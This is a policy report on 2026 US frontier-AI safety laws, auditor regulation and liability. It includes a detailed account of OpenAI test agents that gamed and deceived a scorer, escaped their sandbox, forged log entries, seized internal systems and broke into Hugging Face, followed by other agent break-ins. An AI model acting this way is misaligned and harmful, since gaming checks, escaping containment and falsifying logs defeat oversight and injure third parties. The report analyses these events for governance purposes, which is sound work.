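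| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

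California shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), and Illinois has a similar rule. Developers in California send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also takes reports from the public (Governor of California, 2025). The California Legislature exempted the developers' reports from public records requests. New York set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. All three states leave it to the attorney general to seek penalties in court.

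The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In Illinois, it covers the theft of a model or the loss of control over one if somebody is hurt, and any harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and only if the deception shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. If an agent escaped and stayed inside another company's computers for a weekend, the incident might therefore not count if nobody was hurt.

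The Illinois law relies more on reputation than on fines. The framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of any such developer's revenue. If an Illinois audit cost $2 million, a developer would save money by skipping the first one. This probably won't happen often, because skipping an audit would attract bad publicity, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

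Victims cannot sue under the Illinois act, but it leaves their other legal rights intact. If an auditor reported in a published audit that a developer had ignored its own release rules, a victim's lawyer could use that finding in a negligence suit.

### Who the laws cover

The Illinois act defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by moving sales to a subsidiary.

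Suppose company M trains such a model, and X builds its purchasing agent on it.

| Company | Trains a model above 10²⁶ operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | Main duties in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, an established model developer | Yes | Yes | Safety framework, audit, incident reports, detailed report on each new model |
| N, a start-up with its own large model | Yes | No | Incident reports and a basic report on each new model |
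| X, which builds agents on M's model | No | Either | None |

X has no duties even if it runs a network of a million agents. Neither do Y and Z if they too use other companies' models. M has duties, but mistakes like the wrong carton order or the $10 million of ruined goods are far too small to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. The act requires N to report critical incidents, but the section on civil penalties names only large frontier developers.

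The text does not make clear whether it covers a company that downloads and adapts another developer's frontier model. The original training counts towards the model's total computing power, so the adapted model could exceed the threshold, but the company might argue that it did not train the model "using" that much computing power.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should apply based on characteristics of the company rather than a particular model or use. They limit the proposal to the most advanced systems, which they estimate five to ten American companies can afford to build. Ball later joined the White House science office and now works at OpenAI.

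Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against regulating models begins with SB 1047, which also used the 10²⁶ threshold. Critics expected that threshold to cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing got cheaper, so legislators added a minimum training cost of $100 million. They also point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that a system's abilities depend partly on the computing power it uses while running. A law based only on how a company trained one model can therefore miss dangers that arise when models are combined, as they often are in an agent network.

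One objection to regulating uses is that the burden falls first on customers. A hospital or bank that has to complete paperwork for every AI tool may buy fewer of them, which also hurts developers. Another objection is that rules on particular uses would not deal well with a model that deceives its developer during training, before anyone uses it.

Under their alternative, a law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. The regulator could then look at everything the company does, including how it protects secret algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They compare this with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly.

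The three state laws already do part of this by combining a model threshold with a revenue threshold. A spending threshold would probably work better than a revenue threshold for a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing yet. N could be such a company.

However, a company's size is an imperfect guide to danger. A small company might cheaply adapt a powerful open model, remove its safeguards and still fall below any sensible spending threshold. A large company with harmless products might have to comply because of its research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that company-based rules should be the only ones, and they set aside narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims.

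The proposal helps when one large company builds or runs an agent network, but it does not cover X, Y and Z if all three are small. Legislators could instead base the threshold on the activity, such as the total value of payments a company's agents make each year. Z would then have duties because it moves money, much as a stockbroker has duties because it sends orders to an exchange.

### What an Illinois auditor would examine

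A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

Suppose M's safety framework promises that staff will test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model succeeds in more than 10% of trials, M will sell it only to approved customers, and a senior safety officer must sign off on each release. An audit could proceed as follows.

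1. The auditor reads the framework and checks that it covers the ten subjects in the act. These include M's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models inside the company.
2. The auditor picks a release and asks for the raw test results. M's public report gives a success rate of 8%. The records show that M tested a version two weeks older than the one it sold, and that the later version scored 14%.
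3. The auditor checks who knew about the second result. If the safety officer learned of it only after the release, the signature meant little, and M's internal controls failed.
4. The auditor asks M to explain, describes the deviation and M's reasons for it, and recommends a change, such as blocking any release until staff have tested the final version.
5. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also state whether M substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. It must list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw.

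M then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. M may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why. The state agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the act lets M apply the same redactions when they ask for access. M must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

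The act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. That clearly includes the full versions of anything M published in redacted form. It should also include test records and logs, since nobody could check the 8% figure without them. It is less clear whether it includes the model itself. M could argue that an auditor needs documents to check compliance, not new tests. M may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to check the work.

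### What a clean audit leaves open

The audit shows whether M followed a framework that M wrote itself. If M had set its threshold at 50% instead of 10%, it could have sold the same model to everyone and still received a clean finding. The act requires M to describe how it takes account of national and international standards, but sets no minimum level of safety. Publication helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare M's threshold with its competitors' and criticise a lax one.

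The duty to report incidents is in a separate section of the act, which the compulsory audit does not cover. The auditor would check whether M's framework explains how M responds to incidents and whether M followed the framework, but would not have to look for incidents that M failed to report to the state.

An audit of M would also reveal little about how M's model behaves in other companies' networks. M may have logs of what X's agent sent to the model and what the model returned. It would not normally have the messages that Y and Z exchanged through a competitor's model, or know whether Z's payment went through. The auditor could check whether M had tested its model in simulated networks, but only if M's framework promised such tests or the auditor thought them necessary to manage a catastrophic risk. The auditor also comes only once a year, and X may change its partners and instructions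 many times between visits.

The Illinois audit is much better suited to networks inside AI laboratories than to chains like the retailer's. M's framework must cover risks from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and M must send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If M uses hundreds of agents for its own research, the auditor can ask for their logs, because M holds them all.

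### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires its auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with experts on the safety of frontier models, but it did not create a licence or register for them. In September 2026 California became the first state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq, but unlike Illinois it did not require any developer to have an audit.

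AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, according to the official summary of the final law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The law defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. Earlier in the session, the definition in the companion bill SB 813 also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final definition omits these assessments, so a laboratory that only tests models for dangerous abilities probably won't have to register.

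Independence rules bar registered auditors from accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it, and from taking on an audit if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. According to Mondaq, they also cannot evaluate their own earlier work. They cannot assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. If M's head of testing joined an audit firm in March, she could not audit M's tests that summer.

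In each report, the auditor must give the audit's scope, results and limitations, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and how the company should fix any deficiencies. The auditor must sign and date the report and keep it with the supporting documents for at least ten years. The requirement to state limitations is useful for agents because an auditor of X, for example, would have to disclose that it had tested X's agent only with partners X chose.

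Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because their own board supervises them. An earlier version of the bill would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

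SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization, a private body that the state has approved to assess AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text. Applicants must show technical expertise and describe the tests and measurements they propose to use. The state can suspend or remove them for reasons including conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts will help identify the standards.

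Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but as in Illinois, the fee cannot depend on the result. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

Developers' main incentive to use it is a one-sentence provision on lawsuits. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq says that the exact meaning is unclear but that courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

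If the warehouse owner sues X for negligence after the pipes burst, X can show that an auditor checked its agent against a state-identified standard. The court can consider this but still find that X should have made its agent confirm the date. If the standard did not cover handoffs, the audit would be weak evidence that X took care with them. The owner might also obtain the audit report in the lawsuit and learn that the auditor had warned X about ambiguous dates. An audit therefore helps a company most if the company acts on the findings.

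### Can private auditors be independent?

The idea behind SB 813 came partly from Fathom, a non-profit that the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants governments to decide what counts as safe and private experts to determine whether a system meets that standard. He argues that this would separate technical facts from political choices. Companies that joined the scheme would receive some protection from liability. California's final law offers less protection, because an audit counts only as evidence.

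Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a related plan in 2023, in which a government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. As Scholl describes their plan, a private regulator could impose real penalties on a developer. Under Fathom's plan, a verifier's only sanction is to withhold certification, which may also mean giving up a paying client.

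Supporters of both plans hope that competition among verifiers will improve the methods for testing AI. These methods are immature, and a government agency might choose one and keep it for years. Rival verifiers could try several, and the government could withdraw approval from any whose clients caused harm.

Scholl answers that developers will choose the most lenient verifier, as banks chose lenient rating agencies before 2008. He also doubts that private testing can keep politics out. Good evidence that vaccines are safe has not protected them from political attack, he notes, and Freedman does not explain why AI tests would fare better.

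Banning fees that depend on an audit's result does not remove the problem, because an auditor also wants to be hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from M and expects five more years of work if M is satisfied. A harsh finding would cost it $15 million in future fees. A lenient finding carries a 5% chance that the state will find out and end the auditor's approval, which would cost it $100 million of business from all its clients. The expected cost of leniency is therefore only $5 million. The state would have to catch more than 15% of lenient findings to make honesty more profitable.

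Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. She asks what they are leaving out of their reports. These accounts don't prove that anyone has softened a finding, though that would be hard to prove.

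Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. No evaluator would then depend on one company's fees, but that would not be enough if a company could still choose which evaluators to admit. In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as company safety staff, and let the groups control what they publish.

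Having the state assign auditors would deal with both problems. In the example above, the auditor would no longer lose future work from M after a harsh finding, so even a 5% chance of losing its approval would be a reason to be honest. Scholl warns that random assignment would end the competition between auditors, but officials could instead give more work to auditors whose findings held up when others repeated their tests. The officials would need enough expertise to judge this, and auditors might then try to please them instead of the developers.

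People also disagree about whether audits should be compulsory. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will commission tests to reassure the public without really looking for problems, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Both could be right, since a compulsory audit covers companies that would otherwise refuse one, but a company that already wanted to find its own mistakes may learn less from an audit done for compliance.

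### Who could do the work?

Even willing developers may struggle to find an auditor. James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, argue that the Illinois act relies on a profession that does not exist. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules and can hire experts on frontier models. The Malackowskis think these firms will find it harder to build that expertise into an audit method that meets the profession's standards and keeps the firm independent. Specialised evaluation laboratories have the technical knowledge, but they test models and do not usually certify that a company complied with a law. The Malackowskis run an AI auditing company, so they would gain from a new profession with its own standards and accreditation.

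They also argue that many evaluation laboratories have the kind of research relationships with developers that the act forbids. This seems too strong, because the act bars financial interests between auditor and developer but expressly allows fees. A laboratory that owned shares in M would be disqualified, but one that M had once paid to test a model would not necessarily be.

An accounting firm and an evaluation laboratory could work together on an Illinois audit. In the example of M's cyberattack test, accountants could trace who approved the release, while the laboratory's engineers could judge whether the test was good. An audit that goes beyond catastrophic risk requires even more kinds of expertise. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and also want auditors to examine the incentives inside companies.

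Few developers will need an annual audit at first, perhaps no more than the five to ten companies Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. This makes the shortage of auditors easier to manage, but each client would also provide a large share of its auditor's income, which makes it harder for the auditor to stay independent.

### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November recommendations

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two auditor laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The state must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028. It must complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

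The order also put four questions to a group of experts, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*: whether to place verifiers inside AI laboratories, whether to have them check the documents that developers file under state law, whether to require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and whether to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

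*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names the four experts: Hadfield, the former White House officials Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor. State agencies published the resulting report in November. It recommends replacing much of the voluntary system that California had created two months earlier. The state would set minimum safety standards, and large developers would have to undergo independent checks during training, development and use.

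Verifiers would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. This goes well beyond Illinois, where a developer can redact what regulators see. It would also fix the weakness in M's framework, because M could no longer choose a 50% threshold if the state required a stricter one. The experts suggest that California consider having officials assign evaluations to verifiers, which would answer much of Scholl's objection.

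CalMatters describes several other proposals. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, who may know about problems that current staff are afraid to mention. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research, and the state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

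The state could also order a developer to shut down a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order once the danger had passed and investigate afterwards.

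None of these proposals is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The proposals cover only catastrophic risk, so they would not help a retailer with too many cartons or a job applicant ranked unfairly by a hiring network.

A shutdown order would be an imprecise way to stop an agent network. If M had to switch off its model, every agent built on it would stop, including those that book hospital appointments or pay wages. Agents in the same network that ran on another company's model would keep running, and so would copies of any model that people had already downloaded. To stop only the dangerous agents, officials would need to know which ones they were and which companies ran them. M might be able to identify the customer accounts from its own records, but finding the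 rest of the network would require common identifiers and handoff records, which few companies keep.

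## The agent break-ins of 2026 and what investigators could establish

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents being tested by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran all the agents and held most of the logs, so investigators did not have to piece together records from several companies, as they would after a failure in the retailer's chain. Even so, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were responsible.

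### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them.

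About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving one another notes in a shared software store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
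| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the store, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
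| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI made the connection partly by chance. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI system, but the two companies did not connect these facts until they spoke. An agent identifier of the kind that Hadfield and colleagues propose might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but only if the agents had carried it while using other people's passwords.

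OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by METR's count roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon found a way to generate the right answers without doing the tasks. They expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained that way, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check. Hundreds of agents then worked on deceiving the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face began mainly as a search for information about how the scorer worked.

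No person appointed an agent to orchestrate the others, but one agent took on much of that role. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work originating with this agent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

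### What the records showed

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the main message board and the records of about 1,300 agents, including each agent's written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could establish how the attack started, how it spread and what reasons the agents gave for joining.

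The investigators also checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Few companies could give an outsider such a complete record of a large agent network.

However, the agents had interfered with some of the evidence. The records of at least 96 agents contained false entries, because the agents had found a way to make the log show one command while the computer ran another. The false entries METR found were all small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained control of the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it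 out.

Signed handoff records would not fully solve this problem, because an entry may already be false when the software signs it. The logging software therefore has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach.

Many agents' records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used AI agents to read them. These assistants mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR found them unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent responsible had given the change a misleading label. METR tried to check the assistants' work by hand but expects that some errors remain.

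### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would address seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how much damage the agents did, how well OpenAI responded or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The investigators could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

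METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at normal prices. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR also acknowledges that it wants to keep good relations with AI companies and not discourage them from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

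Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong, an online forum, criticized these terms. One argued that nobody should call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could refuse to admit the investigators next time, and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back and given them more data.

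The findings about the agents seem credible, since METR could test the records for gaps and much of what it reported was embarrassing for OpenAI. The public has much less reason to trust OpenAI's account of its own conduct. METR did not see that account before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

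The inquiry was also not an audit in this report's sense, because it did not measure OpenAI against stated criteria. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Under the present voluntary arrangement, the company decides what independent researchers may ask.

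### Break-ins at other companies

After the July attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its past test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic evidently had the records it needed, but it did not discover the break-ins until the review.

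Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Meta blamed Irregular, the contractor running the test, which had accidentally left the model connected to the internet. A Google case also involved Irregular.

Another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the agent saw no personal health data. The government learned of the access about twelve weeks after it happened.

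The table compares these cases. "Not stated" means that Mint's summary does not give the information.

| Target | Who detected the break-in | Time to disclosure | Who was responsible for the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its own agents | 7 days after the attack ended to tell Hugging Face, 8 to tell the public | OpenAI |
| Three organisations | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | About three months or more for the earliest case | Anthropic ran the review; contractor not stated |
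| Another company, by Meta's model | Not stated | Not stated | Irregular, according to Meta |
| Australian portal | Not stated | About 12 weeks to tell the government | Not stated |

In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted unexpectedly with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that OpenAI said the models gathered only public information and did not compromise the systems.

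These cases are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in ordinary business use. Most involved developers' own agents in tests or training, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. The public also knows about most of them only because the developers disclosed them. A company that never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose, so the number of known incidents depends partly on which companies searched.

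### What a negligence claim would have to prove

To win a negligence case against OpenAI in an American court, Hugging Face would need to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm for which the law allows compensation. In California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from defending itself by arguing that the agents acted autonomously.

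The earlier alerts would be Hugging Face's best evidence of carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that OpenAI missed or did not act on. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in the same test had taken control of an internal system. Hugging Face could argue that a reasonable company would then have kept the test switched off until it understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

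OpenAI would reply that it did act. It shut down the compromised system, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the weaknesses it had found before it restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. But Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted the exact flaw. It could argue that another escape was foreseeable because agents had already escaped at least once.

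OpenAI might not bear all the blame. The agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and used passwords that its customers had left exposed on the internet. In most American states, a court can reduce damages if the victim was also careless.

The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. If Hugging Face spent money mainly on investigating the attack and replacing passwords, OpenAI could invoke the economic loss rule. Hugging Face would then have to persuade the court that interference with its servers and data counted as property damage. Because OpenAI was a customer, Hugging Face might also have a claim under its terms of service.

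METR's report shows what the agents did and that they came from OpenAI's test, but it would not help much to prove carelessness, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded safeguards and the company's response. Hugging Face would need a court to order OpenAI to hand over its internal messages about the June and July alerts.

The Meta case also raises the question of who should pay for damage when a contractor runs the test. Companies are usually not liable for harm caused by their independent contractors, which would favour Meta. But American courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work, and the victim could argue that testing a model's ability to hack qualifies.

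### The hacking statute and its intent requirement

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Intent is hard to prove because no person decided to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack practice targets inside the sandbox. The act requires intentional access, although some parts require less than intent for the damage that follows. Even if the staff should have realised after 5 July that the agents might attack someone else, ignoring that risk would be recklessness or carelessness, which falls short of intent. The act also rules out civil suits over the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not simply present a complaint about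 a badly designed sandbox as a hacking claim.

Hugging Face could try to attribute the agents' apparent intent to OpenAI. If an employee broke into a competitor's computers to finish a work assignment, a court might attribute the employee's intent to the employer. The agents' written reasoning looks like strong evidence of intent, and Gervais and Nay's proposal would let a court use it. But courts have not adopted that proposal, and a federal appeals court in California has since described an AI agent as a tool.

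### Amazon v. Perplexity

The appeals court's case concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon wanted to keep the assistant out, and a lower court had temporarily barred it from the site. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted that order. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

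The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court treated the assistant as a tool because the statute applies to people and companies. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the decision may give AI developers some protection from claims under the statute.

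The court's reasoning in the Perplexity case would probably not give OpenAI the same protection in the Hugging Face case. Perplexity's users had asked its assistant to shop on Amazon, so the court could attribute the access to them. No customer had asked OpenAI's agents to do anything. OpenAI built and ran the agents itself, so it would be responsible for the access if responsibility falls on whoever uses the tool. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the access.

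The ruling is also narrow. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims, and sent the case back to the lower court. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence. They added that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control what its users do.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's article on his blog, expects courts to look more closely at how much the software's provider helps the user. He thinks a provider that helps enough could become the party that is legally acting, but nobody yet knows how much help that would take. If the agents in the warehouse example entered Z's systems without permission, a court would have to decide whether the retailer had "accessed" the systems of a company it did not know existed, a question the Perplexity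 ruling does not settle.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Twenty-nine Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August to ask how their systems had escaped (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). They also called for hearings. The letters could put pressure on the companies but did not oblige them to answer.

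The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel answers. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites an unnamed source who said that the FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, which suggests that the attack did not prompt the inquiry.

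The FTC plans to demand documents and question senior executives, and Mint reports that METR will receive demands too. The agency might therefore obtain material that OpenAI kept out of METR's public report. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

The FTC's legal task differs from Hugging Face's. The FTC can act against a business practice as unfair without proving that anyone intended harm. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Consumer injury is difficult to show here because the known victims were mostly companies and government bodies. The FTC could also bring a deception case if a company had misled customers about its safeguards.

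Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm from their products. He rejects the idea that agents are independent actors, and argues that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do. That reasoning works well when a user orders an agent to break into a website, but less well for the July attack, in which OpenAI told its agents to solve a test and they attacked Hugging Face instead.

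The FTC has often settled cases over poor data security by requiring companies to hire an outside assessor every two years, in some cases for twenty years. It could seek similar terms from an AI developer under existing law. Such an order could cover the questions that OpenAI kept out of METR's inquiry, including whether the company's safeguards were adequate and whether its staff responded properly to alerts.

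## Federal proposals for licenses, audits and liability in 2026

The FTC has to apply a consumer protection law that Congress wrote long before AI agents existed. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on severe AI risks, so the federal government relied mainly on promises from AI companies. Several bills would replace those promises with audits, licenses or liability. Most of these bills cover companies that train the largest models, not companies that connect other people's agents.

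### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

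1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

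The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires similar layers for company accounts, but it also created a public body to inspect the auditors. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. A company can therefore choose its auditor, help write the criteria and withhold the findings.

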